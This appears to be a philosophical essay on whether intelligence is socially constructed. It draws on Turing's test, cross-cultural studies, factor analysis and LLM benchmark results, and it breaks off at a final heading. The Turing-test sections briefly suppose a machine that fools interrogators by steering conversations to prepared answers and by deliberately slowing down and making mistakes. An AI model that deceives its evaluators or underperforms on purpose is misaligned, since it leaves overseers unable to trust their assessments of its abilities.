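# Is intelligence socially constructed, and when do evolved intuitions about minds mislead?

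## What does it mean to call intelligence socially constructed?

In everyday use, intelligence means being good at learning, reasoning and solving problems. Psychologists have tried to measure it for more than a century and engineers have tried to build it since the 1950s, but neither group has settled on a definition. Some philosophers and social scientists say that intelligence is socially constructed, meaning that it exists, or is the way it is, because of social practices. Money is the standard example, since a banknote buys bread only because people accept it. Whether intelligence resembles money depends on which of several claims "socially constructed" stands for, and it is easy to move from a modest claim to a radical one.

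The question has become practical because people now judge AI systems as well as each other. For example, Noam Brown of OpenAI claims that the company's large language model (LLM) GPT-6.2 Astra surpasses top human intelligence in some domains. An LLM is an AI system that a developer trains to predict text and usually trains further to act as an assistant. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports some supporting evidence from an earlier version, which scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of expert-level mathematics problems.

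GPT-6.2 Astra also gets easy questions wrong. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, put 544 elementary prompts to 18 models. One prompt shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The answer is four, and models from several companies miss it. The prompts are grouped into sets of four close variants, and the strictest score credits a model only for answering consistently across both repeated attempts and variants. The best model reached 92.4%. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, identifies that model as GPT-6.2 Astra.

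Kelly and colleagues kept a seed question only if at least one of five test models had failed it at least once in four tries, and only if a failure would look absurd. Because the questions were selected this way, the 92.4% figure doesn't estimate how often Astra fails at easy things in general. The top five models also solved every family at least once when they had four attempts, so the shortfall reflects performance (what a system does on a particular occasion) more than competence (what it is able to do).

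Observers draw different conclusions from this record. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, credits the model with very high intelligence but very low wisdom, since it solves extremely hard problems but misjudges what the user wanted. Observers had also disagreed about the earlier GPT-6 Astra. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggesting that people may one day look back on it as the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine with the breadth of a human mind. Greg Kamradt, whose foundation runs one of the tests the model had just topped, declined to call it AGI. The cognitive scientist Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, found it impressive but denied that the result proved general intelligence.

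More testing could tell Marcus how robust the model's abilities are, but it would not settle the whole dispute, because the disputants disagree about what the word means. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* describes a common assumption behind such disputes, the "linear model", on which all intelligent beings fall somewhere on a single scale from less to more intelligent. The assumption rarely causes trouble among humans, since anyone who can do research mathematics can also count mugs, but Astra has no obvious place on the scale.

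### What is constructed, and how

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Naturalistic Approaches to Social Construction* gives claims of social construction the form "X socially constructs Y". Much confusion comes from leaving Y vague. The philosopher Ian Hacking took up this problem in his 1999 book *The Social Construction of What?*, where he distinguished constructing an idea from constructing the object it is about. In one of his examples, laws, agencies and activists produced the classification "woman refugee", but the women it describes had fled their homes regardless. The two can interact, because a woman who learns that officials classify her this way may change how she presents herself and, over time, how she lives. They are still different things, so evidence that people invented the classification is not by itself evidence about the people in it.

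For intelligence, the idea is the concept a community uses to sort people, animals and machines, and the object is whatever those people, animals and machines can do. A historian who traces the concept to particular schools and armies is telling us about the idea.

How much that history matters depends on whether things could have gone otherwise. *The Debunking Project and Feminism in Metaphysics* (2015), a set of course notes on the philosopher Sally Haslanger, describes two views. An "idea determinist" thinks that a subject's inherent structure more or less forces our understanding of it, while an "idea constructionist" thinks that a completely different theory could have served just as well. The same person can be a determinist about the concept of temperature and a constructionist about the concept of intelligence, as many people probably are.

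Haslanger distinguishes two ways social factors can construct something. They construct it *causally* when they help bring it about or make it the way it is, and *constitutively* when they are part of what it is to be that thing. A rough test is to imagine the social factors suddenly disappearing. If everyone stopped accepting banknotes, the paper would still exist but would no longer be money, so social practice constitutes money. If every school closed, adults who had learned long division there could still do it, so schooling caused their skill but isn't part of what the skill is.

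With these distinctions in hand, the phrase "intelligence is socially constructed" can mean any of the following:

- The concept has a local history. Particular people put it together for particular purposes, and others might have drawn its boundaries elsewhere.
- The measure rests on conventions, such as which tasks go into a test and what number counts as average.
- Society partly causes the trait, for instance through schooling.
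- Valuation partly constitutes the trait, so that being intelligent consists partly in having abilities that people prize.
- Nothing real answers to the word.

Only the last of these claims means that people who argue over Astra's intelligence are arguing about nothing. Readers tend to take "socially constructed" in this last sense, though none of the other claims implies it.

### History and convention

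There is good evidence that local history has shaped the concept of intelligence. Noema's *Rethinking Intelligence In A More-Than-Human World* notes that elite groups of white men once served as the standard for human intelligence, and that humans then became the standard for animals. Cultures also differ in what they count as intelligent. For machines, Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* describes how the definition has changed as AI has improved, starting with Alan Turing's 1950 test, which a machine passes if a human judge, communicating by text, cannot reliably tell it from a person.

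Every concept has a history, though, including those that turned out to refer to something real. Nobody had a thermometer in antiquity, and people began to distinguish heat from temperature only a few centuries ago, but water froze long before then.

Temperature is useful for thinking about measures too. A reading in Fahrenheit comes from a reading in Celsius by F = 1.8C + 32. The 1.8 and the 32 are conventions about the size of a degree and the position of zero. Two bodies at 10 and 20 degrees Celsius are at 50 and 68 in Fahrenheit, so "twice as hot" is an artefact of the scale, but both scales agree about which body is warmer. An IQ score has a similar form:

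IQ = 100 + 15 × (x − m) / s

Here x is a person's raw score, and m and s are the average and the standard deviation (the typical spread) in a reference group of the same age. Test makers chose the 100 and the 15, and they could have chosen 500 and 100 without changing who outscores whom.

The comparison is too favourable to IQ in one respect. Physicists can say what temperature is without mentioning thermometers, and they use that theory to correct the instruments. Psychologists have no theory of intelligence as good as that. The psychologist Edwin Boring complained in 1923 that intelligence is what the tests test. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, read him as objecting that psychologists had set aside most of what the word means in favour of whatever they could measure. That is a serious worry about whether the tests measure intelligence, but it doesn't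 settle whether there is something for them to measure, or whether the general factor that psychologists extract from the scores is that thing.

AI tests have their own conventions, and some matter much more than the choice of a zero point. ARC-AGI-3, the test that Kamradt's foundation runs, puts a system in unfamiliar puzzle environments without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for the model, 62.7% and 99.9%. For the lower score, the software around the model let it carry forward notes that it chose to keep. For the higher score, the software also preserved the model's internal reasoning state between requests and compressed long conversations. The effort setting differed as well. The scores measure two different arrangements, so no formula converts one into the other the way 1.8C + 32 converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. Both scores record something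 that happened, but someone has to decide which arrangement counts as "the model", and the test doesn't determine that.

### Causes and values

Society causes some of the differences in what people can do. Severe iodine deficiency before birth and in early childhood impairs brain development, and fewer children grow up impaired where the government requires iodine in table salt. The law's effect on the brain is real even though its cause is social.

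Some social influences on test scores work differently. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite critics who point to teachers' expectations and to stereotype threat, the idea that people do worse when they fear confirming a stereotype about their group. Anxiety during a test might lower only the score, while years of low expectations might lower the underlying ability too. Someone who says that society shapes intelligence should specify which effect they mean, since the remedies differ.

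Philosophers have sometimes treated causal construction as less interesting than constitutive construction. Marques (2017), in *The Relevance of Causal Social Construction*, disputes the view that causal construction matters less for social justice. Her position is strong in the case of intelligence, because a government can act on the iodine example right away, whatever philosophers decide about the nature of the trait.

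Intelligence is a *thick concept*, one that both describes and evaluates. Calling an act "cruel", for example, means reporting that it causes suffering and also condemning it. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that anyone who defines intelligence has to decide which behaviour is desirable, and that the same is true of defining AGI. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by economically valuable work, while the "coffee test", proposed by the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, requires a machine to enter an average American home and make coffee. A system without hands could meet the charter's standard but would fail Wozniak's, because the two definitions reflect different judgements about what is worth doing.

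A *response-dependent* concept is one whose application depends partly on how suitable observers react. Whether a joke is funny, for example, depends partly on whether people laugh. In *What is intelligent life?*, the archaeologists Desmond and Haslam defend such a view of intelligence. They think humans call behaviour intelligent when it solves a problem in a way the observer did not expect. They compare intelligence to a rainbow, which appears only to someone standing at the right angle to the sun and the water droplets.

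The rainbow is a good example, but it proves less than Desmond and Haslam want. Sunlight bends in the droplets whether or not anyone is standing there, which is why everyone who does stand there sees the same bands. Their example of *Portia* jumping spiders also involves something that happens without observers. These spiders can plan a roundabout route to their prey and then follow it with the prey out of sight. This surprised people who expected less of spiders, but as Desmond and Haslam remark, the discovery changed nothing about what the spiders had been doing all along. Even if "intelligent" partly describes our reactions, we are reacting to an ability the spiders have.

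Depending on people doesn't make something less real. Money depends entirely on people, yet running out of it can ruin someone. According to *Sally Haslanger and Metaphysical Realism*, Haslanger holds a similar view of social structures: they are real because they influence what people do, even though nobody can see or touch them. Epstein (2025), in *Social Ontology*, also separates theories of how social things are constructed from theories of what the resulting things are like.

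### When nothing answers to the word

Chemists once explained burning by the release of a substance called phlogiston, which turned out not to exist. Desmond and Haslam cite this case to make the fair point that having a word for something does not guarantee that it exists. But they conclude that intelligence is real and is not *one* thing, which is different from concluding that it does not exist. If the word "intelligence" covers a jumble of abilities, it refers to several real things, unlike "phlogiston".

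Every claim of social construction short of the radical one is true of high blood pressure as a disease category. The concept's history is tied to the invention of instruments that could measure blood pressure. The threshold is a convention. When two American heart associations lowered it from 140/90 to 130/80 in 2017, millions of people acquired a diagnosis without any change in their arteries. Society helps cause the condition, for example through salty food. The category also involves a value judgment, since pressure is "too high" only relative to the health that people want. Yet the pressure is real and causes strokes, so the modest claims, even taken together, do not entail that a word refers to nothing real.

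Chemists gave up phlogiston because oxygen explained burning better. To show that intelligence does not exist either, someone would have to explain why some people, animals and machines solve problems that others cannot, without appealing to any ability or group of abilities that the word refers to. A history of the concept does not provide that explanation.

### Quick judgements about minds

People usually decide that someone is clever by *intuition*, a judgement that comes quickly and without conscious reasoning, rather than by consulting a definition. These intuitions are part of *folk psychology*, the everyday practice of explaining and predicting what others do by their beliefs, desires, character and intelligence. Some are probably *evolved intuitions*, products of a disposition that natural selection favoured in ancestral conditions. Desmond and Haslam suggest that selection favoured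 it because our ancestors' lives depended on noticing who could solve problems such as how to deal with a leopard.

These judgements rely on traits that go together in humans. A person who speaks to you in complex sentences can very likely also plan dinner. According to Desmond and Haslam, we can infer this because language is a sign of a human, and humans are good at planning. The inference is sound for people, but it may not hold for a system that acquired its sentences another way.

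One error is to trust intuitions about minds where they do not apply. This can lead people to overestimate or underestimate a system's abilities. Someone impressed by Astra's prose may think it understands a request when it does not, and someone who sees it miscount mugs may conclude that it cannot do serious mathematics. Both assume that these abilities go together in Astra as they would in a person.

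The opposite error is to discard intuitions when they are informative. An essay from Long Now disagrees with critics who hold that a model can only be a simulacrum of an intelligent entity, no matter what it does. That view makes every observation of the system irrelevant, whether quick or slow. But some quick judgements are good evidence. For example, a user who sees at once that Astra's answer has missed the point of a request is usually right, because the user made the request.

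## What do people mean by intelligence, and does it depend on who is judging?

People judge someone clever by comparing that person with their idea of a clever person. In 1981 the American psychologist Robert Sternberg and his colleagues asked people in a college library, at a railway station and at a supermarket to list behaviour typical of an intelligent person. Other people then rated how well each item described their ideal. The ratings clustered into practical problem-solving, verbal ability and social competence, which included behaviour such as admitting mistakes. IQ tests don't measure whether someone admits mistakes, so they cover only part of what these Americans meant by intelligence.

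In *Street Smarts*, a philosophical account of the everyday concept of intelligence, Curry (2021) takes from this study the idea that people have several prototypes of intelligence. Someone who wonders whether a colleague is "book-smart" pictures a good reader who is quick at arithmetic, while someone who wonders whether she is "street-smart" pictures a person who can read a situation and make money. People aren't puzzled when a colleague fits one picture but not the other.

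### How the concept varies

Prototypes also differ between groups and tend to follow local ideas of success. In one study that Curry cites, white and Asian parents in the United States cared most about achievement at school and thought of intelligence mainly as analytical ability, while Latino parents cared more about success with other people and thought of it mainly as social competence.

Robert Serpell, who worked in rural eastern Zambia in the 1970s, found that Chewa people considered obedience and cooperation central to intelligence. At about the same time, Mallory Wober reported that Baganda villagers in Uganda associated intelligence with being slow and careful, while more Westernised Ugandans associated it with speed. Timed tests reward speed, so they are closer to the Westernised Ugandans' idea of intelligence than to the villagers'.

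In 2001 Elena Grigorenko and colleagues described four words related to intelligence used by the Luo people of western Kenya. *Rieko* covers knowledge and skill, *luoro* covers respect, *winjo* is a grasp of how to handle practical problems, and *paro* is initiative. Curry notes that the Luo recognise four corresponding kinds of success.

It is unclear how much of this variation is disagreement about intelligence and how much is a difference in vocabulary. Researchers translate the Chewa word *nzelu* as "intelligence", but "wisdom" would fit nearly as well, and few English speakers would be surprised that wise people cooperate. Taken alone, *luoro* seems closer to good manners than to intelligence. But translation probably doesn't explain all of the variation, since the Americans in the 1981 study were using the English word and also included social competence.

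### Herbal medicine and school English

*The relationship between academic and practical intelligence* (Sternberg, 2001) describes a study of whether academic and practical ability are separate, conducted in Usenge, a village in western Kenya. According to Curry, more than 95% of the children there have illnesses caused by parasites, and they treat themselves and others with herbal medicines.

Eighty-five children aged 12 to 15, 43 boys and 42 girls, took a test of their tacit knowledge of the medicines, meaning knowledge that people pick up in daily life without formal lessons. Villagers consider this knowledge important for coping with life there. The children also took two conventional tests. One measured *fluid intelligence*, which is abstract reasoning that doesn't depend on a particular subject. The other used English vocabulary to measure *crystallized intelligence*, which draws on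 acquired knowledge.

Children who knew more about the medicines tended to know fewer English words, but their knowledge of the medicines was uncorrelated with their fluid-reasoning scores.

The first of these results, from 85 children, counts against a strong link between abstract reasoning and knowledge of remedies in this group, but it could easily have missed a weak one. Correlations range from −1 to 1. When two things are unrelated, about 95% of samples of 85 people will show a correlation between about −0.22 and 0.22 by chance (±2/√n for a sample of n people), so a value in that range is hard to distinguish from no link.

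The negative correlation probably has a lot to do with how the children spent their time. They speak English at school, so children who are often in class learn it, while those who spend that time with a healer learn remedies instead. Illness could have a similar effect, because a child who is frequently sick misses lessons and takes a lot of medicine. Neither explanation requires the two abilities to conflict. Both tests measure what a child has learned, which depends on opportunity as well as ability.

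Many families in Usenge see little practical value in Western schooling, and some people refuse to take bookish children as apprentices. Curry draws the bolder conclusion that the children the village considers smart will predictably skip school, and that a neighbour might explain a girl's constant reading by saying she always seemed a bit dull. The correlations don't establish this, because they compare knowledge of remedies with test scores, not with villagers' opinions of who is clever. The Luo vocabulary also fits his conclusion poorly, since Usenge is in Luo country and *rieko* can include what a child learns at school.

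The study does show that a respectable test can work badly when used for a purpose it wasn't designed for. An examiner who used English vocabulary to find the children who knew most about treating an illness would have done worse than by choosing at random. Stephen Ceci and Antonio Roazzi described a related case in 1994. Brazilian street children who ran successful businesses typically failed mathematics at school. They could handle numbers when selling things, so their marks reflected their performance in a classroom more than their competence.

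### Curry's relativism

Curry thinks that, despite this variation, calling someone intelligent always means that she is better than most people at solving intellectual problems the speaker considers worth solving. The judgement is comparative, because it ranks her against others, and evaluative, because it includes a view about which problems matter. A healer in Usenge and a schoolteacher in California disagree about which problems matter, but both call people intelligent for being good at solving the ones they value.

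Curry builds a theory on this, which he calls *relativistic interpretivism*. It starts from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's view that intelligence is a disposition, a standing tendency to think and act correctly. When we call a friend punctual, we describe how she tends to behave without offering a theory of her brain, and Ryle thought "clever" works the same way. Curry adds that people's prototypes differ too much for us to assume that they all track the same mental mechanism.

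He then borrows Daniel Dennett's idea of the *intentional stance*, which means predicting something's behaviour by treating it as an agent that has beliefs and desires and is rational enough to act on them. For Dennett, to have beliefs is to behave in ways that this strategy predicts well. Curry extends the idea to intelligence. In his view, a person is intelligent if others can usefully predict, explain, evaluate and influence what she does by treating her as intelligent. They decide whether to treat her that way by comparing her with their prototype.

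Curry argues that a person's ability to solve certain problems is a real pattern in that person's behavior, whether or not anyone notices it. Only its status as *intelligence* depends on a judge. Similarly, whether a dandelion is a weed depends on whether the gardener wants a lawn or a salad, but the dandelion grows the same way for both gardeners.

On Curry's relativist view, two judges can disagree about whether someone is intelligent without either being wrong. He imagines a teacher from San Jose and an uncle from Usenge assessing the same Usenge child. The teacher judges her unintelligent by the standards of an American school, and the uncle judges her intelligent by the standards of the village. Curry holds that both are right, because she is unintelligent relative to the teacher's standard and intelligent relative to her uncle's. He thinks there is no further fact about whether she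 is intelligent apart from any standard.

Sternberg also defends a relative view, that intelligence is the ability to succeed by one's own standards within one's own society. Curry objects that judges use their own standards too, as the teacher and the uncle do. His main argument against non-relative theories is that they imply that whole peoples misjudge intelligence. If a single scale measured everyone's intelligence, or a fixed list of scales as in Howard Gardner's theory of multiple intelligences, villagers who call an illiterate school dropout clever would be systematically mistaken. Curry sees no good reason to think they are, because their judgements help them predict and explain what people do.

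### Can a whole community be wrong?

Whole communities are sometimes mistaken about who is clever. For centuries, many hearing people assumed that deaf people who did not speak were stupid, and the English word "dumb" still means both "unable to speak" and "stupid".

Curry can explain this mistake. The hearing people valued good reasoning and practical sense but failed to notice that many deaf people had plenty of both. The ability is real whether or not anyone notices it, so a community can misapply its own standard. People often make smaller errors of this kind. In research he cites, they overestimated their own IQs and overestimated their romantic partners' IQs even more.

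Self-fulfilling judgements are a harder problem for Curry. He emphasises that judgements of intelligence shape people as well as describe them. American parents sign promising children up for test preparation, while Usenge parents find them apprenticeships, and he attributes the twentieth-century rise in IQ scores partly to this effect. If a village considers girls dull and therefore never teaches them about remedies, they will grow up knowing few. Anyone who predicts that they will be bad at treating illness will then be right, but only because the village acted on its judgement of them.

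The grown women may solve fewer of the problems that the village values. That wasn't true of the girls, who might have learned quickly if anyone had taught them, and Curry himself thinks that most people count quick learning as part of intelligence. He can therefore say that the village misjudged the girls. But he can't treat the usefulness of a community's judgements as strong evidence that they are correct, as his argument against non-relative theories requires.

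A community can also be wrong about which problems are worth solving. Suppose a child in Usenge works out which part of the lake shore is giving people parasites, and her neighbours dismiss this as idle curiosity. They want fewer sick children, so by their own aims she has solved an important problem. The natural fix is to count the problems a judge would value if she understood what was at stake. The teacher and the uncle might still differ, since they may want different lives for the child. But some differences between standards would turn out to come from ignorance, which would make the theory less relativistic.

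Judgments of intelligence seem to depend partly on the judge, because people who ask whether someone is intelligent without saying at what may have different problems in mind. Once they specify the problems, the judge matters much less. Whether the child can treat a fever is the same for every observer, and so are GPT-6.2 Astra's record in mathematics and its record with coffee mugs. Observers differ when they try to sum up both of those records in one word.

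### Turing's "emotional concept"

In "Intelligent Machinery", a 1948 report for Britain's National Physical Laboratory, Alan Turing called intelligence an "emotional concept". He wrote that how far we regard an object as intelligent depends as much on our own state of mind and training as on the object's properties. If we can explain and predict what the object does, we feel little temptation to call it intelligent. One person may therefore consider an object intelligent while another, who has worked out its rules, does not.

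Turing then described a small experiment, which Proudfoot (2020) quotes at length in *Rethinking Turing's test and the philosophical implications*. A rather poor chess player sits in one room. His opponent in another room is either a second poor player or a "paper machine", a set of written rules that a third man carries out by hand. Turing said he had tried something similar, and that the first player might find it quite difficult to tell which opponent he had.

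Turing's 1950 test extends this game to typed conversation on almost any subject. An interrogator questions a hidden person and a hidden computer. The computer does well if it fools the interrogator at least as often as a man does in another game, where he pretends to be a woman. In a 1952 radio discussion, Turing added that the interrogator should not be an expert on machines.

Most commentators think Turing's test expresses behaviourism, the view that anything that behaves like a thinker is one. Proudfoot replies that behaviourism doesn't explain the rules. Someone who cared only about the machine's behaviour could set it a series of tasks, but Turing hid the contestants, required the machine to deceive, and counted the interrogator's mistakes. She also rejects James Moor's suggestion that passing the test is evidence of the right processes inside the machine. Turing remarked in 1952 that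 as soon as we can see cause and effect at work in a brain, we regard it as "unimaginative donkey-work" rather than thinking.

On her own reading, Turing had a response-dependent concept of intelligence, like the concept of a funny joke. She gives him roughly the following principle, where x is a computer:

x thinks if, in the actual world, an average interrogator finds x intelligent in an unrestricted imitation game.

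The word "average" excludes experts on machines, and "unrestricted" means the interrogator can raise any topic. The phrase "in the actual world" rules out a well-known counterexample, an imaginary machine that stores a sensible reply for every possible conversation. Such a machine might fool everyone without thinking, but nobody could build it because there are far too many possible conversations. The principle uses "if" rather than "only if" because Turing accepted that an intelligent machine might fail his test.

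Peter Millican and Bernardo Gonçalves read the 1948 remark differently. They take "emotional" to mean something like "prejudiced", and think Turing was warning people against their reactions to machines. In *An Analysis of Turing's Criterion for 'Thinking'*, Proudfoot (2022) replies that Turing used a separate label, "purely emotional", for objections to machine intelligence that he considered irrational. She also points out that the machine in Turing's game succeeds precisely when the interrogator imagines intelligence in it, which would be an odd rule if he thought such reactions were mistakes.

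If intelligence is a response-dependent concept, meaning that it depends partly on how observers respond, it need not be a matter of opinion. Proudfoot (2014), in *Turing's Three Senses of "Emotional"*, notes that only the responses of suitable observers in suitable conditions count, and that the object's own qualities also matter. Turing himself called it absurd to settle whether machines can think by a Gallup poll.

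His game also limits *anthropomorphism*, the tendency to attribute human traits without adequate evidence. The interrogator questions a person and a machine side by side, so an inclination to see a mind behind any text should help both equally. According to Proudfoot, interrogators in the early Loebner contests, a chatbot competition based on Turing's test, were so afraid of mistaking a machine for a person that they preferred to risk the opposite mistake.

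### Do reactions make something intelligent?

In *Deceptive Appearances*, Wheeler (2020) agrees that Turing's concept was response-dependent, but distinguishes two ways in which a concept can depend on responses. On the *transparency* model, having a property is nothing more than producing the right reaction. Red is a plausible example, if being red is just a matter of looking red to people with normal sight in normal light. On the *reference-fixing* model, our reactions pick out some examples, and whatever underlies those examples determines what else the word applies to. For example, people first recognised water by its look, feel and taste. Since water turned out to be H2O, a liquid that seemed just like water but had a different chemical structure would not be water.

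Wheeler thinks intelligence is like water, and that Turing thought so too. When a machine convinces the interrogator, we provisionally call it intelligent, assuming it has whatever computational organisation underlies intelligence. The interrogator's reaction helps fix what the word "intelligence" refers to, but it doesn't make the machine intelligent. Wheeler argues that Proudfoot, by contrast, is committed to the transparency model, because she says no inner process could be enough for thinking.

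One of Wheeler's arguments concerns an engineer who refuses to call a machine intelligent because he understands how it works. Wheeler thinks Turing considered the engineer mistaken. On the transparency model, the engineer's only mistake can be disagreeing with people who know less than he does, which is hard to believe. The reference-fixing model leaves room for him to be wrong about what intelligence really consists in.

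Wheeler also thinks the transparency model may be circular, because an interrogator uses her own intelligence to judge whether something is intelligent. Colour doesn't raise this problem, because an observer doesn't have to be red to have a sensation of red.

The historical evidence is mixed. In his 1948 remark, Turing gives the object's properties as much weight as the observer's state of mind, which fits Wheeler's view. But in the 1952 discussion, the mathematician Max Newman said that the interrogator may not go behind the scenes and criticise the machine's method, and Turing did not object. This fits Proudfoot's view in *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test* that if intelligence is an emotional concept, there is no observer-independent fact about whether something is intelligent.

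Whatever Turing meant, both views have difficulties. Colour works well as a response-dependent concept partly because human eyesight barely changes from one generation to the next, but average interrogators do change. Someone who has used chatbots for years recognises stock phrases that would once have fooled her. The same program could convince the average interrogator in one decade and nobody in the next. Proudfoot's principle doesn't settle which interrogators count.

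Wheeler's view depends on intelligent things having something underlying in common, as samples of water do. He leaves open what kind of computational organisation this would be. Nobody has found one that everything we call intelligent shares, and there might not be one. "Jade", for example, turned out to cover two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. If intelligence is like jade, or is the jumble of abilities that Desmond and Haslam describe, then looking inside a machine may not tell us whether it is intelligent, because there would be no single thing to look for.

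### When a machine fools its judges

These disagreements matter in practice because some LLMs have already passed versions of Turing's test. After a machine convinces its interrogators, engineers might discover that it steered every conversation towards a few topics for which it had prepared answers.

On Proudfoot's reading, the engineers' discovery does not overturn the result unless they also show that the game was unfair, for instance because it wasn't really unrestricted. She doubts that a machine of this kind would do well in a proper game, but that depends on what counts as a proper game. As she notes, Turing didn't say how long it should last or how many rounds it should have. The length matters because a few minutes of clever evasion are much easier to program than a week of conversation.

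Wheeler can withdraw the word "intelligent" as soon as the engineers report, just as a prospector stops calling a nugget gold when it turns out to be fool's gold. His view also allows a machine with the right organisation to be intelligent even if it impresses nobody. The drawback is that someone must decide which organisation is right. If human thinking sets the standard, a machine that solved every problem we gave it by some unfamiliar method might not count as intelligent.

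Curry writes about how people judge each other, but his account extends naturally to judges who mistook a machine for a human. Whether they were also wrong about its intelligence depends on what they cared about. If they valued good conversation and the machine conversed well, they were wrong to think it human but not wrong to think it intelligent by their standard. If they concluded from its fluent talk about medicine that it could diagnose an illness, and it can't, they misapplied their own standard, as the hearing people did with the deaf.

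The interrogator in Turing's game has to decide which player is the human, so a very capable machine can still lose. A computer that instantly multiplies two enormous numbers gives itself away, so to win it has to answer slowly and perhaps make some mistakes. Passing a long, unrestricted test would still be impressive, because without considerable ability it's hard to keep up a conversation that can turn to any subject. But an interrogator who wants to know whether the machine can diagnose illness would learn more by checking its diagnoses than by guessing whether a person typed them.

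## Do test scores show that one thing called intelligence exists?

Early in the twentieth century, Charles Spearman in England and Alfred Binet in France independently noticed that pupils who do well in one school subject tend to do well in others. Spearman concluded that a single mental energy powers all rational thought, so a pupil with plenty of it will succeed at whatever she studies. Binet wanted to find the children who needed extra help at school, and he thought one score summed over many different abilities would help him do that. According to Curry's *On IQ and Other Sciencey Descriptions of Minds* (2025), Binet never considered his test a good measure of intelligence.

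People who score above average on one mental test tend to score above average on others, across a wide range of tests. Psychologists call this pattern the *positive manifold*. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, cite research that puts the average correlation between two such tests at about 0.45 to 0.50. Nobody seriously disputes these correlations, but researchers disagree about what causes them.

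### How one factor summarises many scores

Spearman invented factor analysis, a technique for summarising many correlations with a few numbers. In its simplest form, it splits a person's score on each test into two parts:

score on test i = λᵢ × g + sᵢ

Scores here have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each person has a single value of the general factor, g, which is the same for every test, while sᵢ covers whatever is specific to test i, including luck. The test's *loading*, λᵢ, is its correlation with g. If the specific parts are unrelated to g and to each other, two tests have only g in common, and the correlation between them is the product of their loadings.

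Suppose a vocabulary test has a loading of 0.8, an arithmetic test 0.7 and a puzzle test 0.6. Then the correlations are:

- vocabulary and arithmetic: 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56
- vocabulary and puzzles: 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48
- arithmetic and puzzles: 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42

Nobody can observe g, so psychologists estimate each test's loading from the correlations between tests. The loading for vocabulary, for example, is √(0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42) = 0.8. Squaring a loading gives the share of the variation in that test that g accounts for, which is 64% for vocabulary, 49% for arithmetic and 36% for puzzles. The average is about 50%, at the top of the 40 to 50% range that Ilić and Gignac give for real test batteries.

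Three loadings can reproduce most sets of three positive correlations, so the good fit in this example proves little. A fourth test makes the model easier to refute. If its loading is 0.5, it should correlate with the other three at 0.40, 0.35 and 0.30. The products 0.56 × 0.30, 0.48 × 0.35 and 0.42 × 0.40 should then be equal, and here each is 0.168. Real scores usually depart from this pattern because, for example, two arithmetic tests have more in common with each other than either has with a vocabulary test. Most psychologists therefore add narrower factors beneath g, such as abstract reasoning and acquired knowledge.

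### The same correlations without a common cause

In 1916, the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that the correlations could arise without g producing the scores, so the formula alone doesn't show that g causes them. For example, the mind might contain 100 small elements, with strength in one unrelated to strength in another. Each test would draw on a random selection of them: 64 for vocabulary, 49 for arithmetic and 36 for puzzles.

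Vocabulary and arithmetic will share about 31 elements by chance (64 × 49 / 100 = 31.36). If every element matters equally, the correlation between the two tests is the number they share divided by √(64 × 49), or 31.36 / 56 = 0.56. The same calculation gives 0.48 for vocabulary and puzzles and 0.42 for arithmetic and puzzles. These are the same correlations as in Spearman's model, although this imaginary mind has no general ability. A psychologist who saw only the scores would calculate the same loadings as before and could not tell which kind of mind had produced the scores.

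Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed a different explanation in 2006, called *mutualism*, in which separate abilities strengthen one another as a child develops. They borrowed the mathematics from ecology, where it describes species that help each other grow. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* gives the example of language and thought. A child who knows more words can reason about more things, and a child who reasons well can work out what new words mean. In the model, ability xᵢ grows at the rate

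dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ

The first term describes how ability i would grow on its own, at a speed set by aᵢ and up to a limit Kᵢ. The second term adds the support from other abilities, where Mᵢⱼ is how strongly ability j supports ability i. Growth stops when xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ, so an adult's vocabulary reflects its own limit plus contributions from the abilities that supported it.

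If two abilities support each other with a strength of 0.3, and their limits vary equally and independently from child to child, solving the equations gives x₁ = (K₁ + 0.3K₂) / 0.91 and x₂ = (K₂ + 0.3K₁) / 0.91. Each adult ability depends on both limits, so the two abilities correlate at 2 × 0.3 / (1 + 0.3²), or about 0.55. This is about as strong as the correlation between vocabulary and arithmetic in the earlier example, even though the limits are unrelated.

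Scores from a single day can't distinguish between these theories, but changes over time might. Suppose a school teaches some children a lot of new words. If g is a common cause, their reasoning shouldn't improve unless the lessons raised g itself, and then all their other abilities should improve too. In Thomson's model, reasoning improves straight away to the extent that it uses the elements the children practised. Under mutualism, the larger vocabulary improves reasoning gradually.

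*Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* (Kievit and colleagues, 2017) studied 785 people aged 14 to 25, of whom 566 were tested twice, about a year and a half apart. People with larger vocabularies gained more in reasoning, and people who reasoned better gained more vocabulary. Mutualism fitted these changes better than a g model did. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children* (Kievit, Hofman and Nation, 2019) found the same in 227 children aged 6 to 8. A simulation in the same paper showed that data of this kind could have favoured the rival theories.

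These results count against the idea that a fixed g explains everything. But they cover only two abilities, and the researchers observed the children without intervening. A talkative family might give a child a large vocabulary now and better reasoning next year, even if neither ability helps the other.

Research on schooling comes closer to an experiment. According to *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span*, if g is a common cause of specific abilities, current evidence suggests that education doesn't act on it directly. Mutualism can explain this because, under that theory, there is no g to act on, and education improves particular abilities that may then support others. But a common-cause theory can also explain it if schools teach skills without changing g. The two theories are also partly compatible. Malnutrition, for example, could act as a common cause by holding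 back all of a child's abilities at once, while those abilities continued to support one another.

### Other cultures and earlier generations

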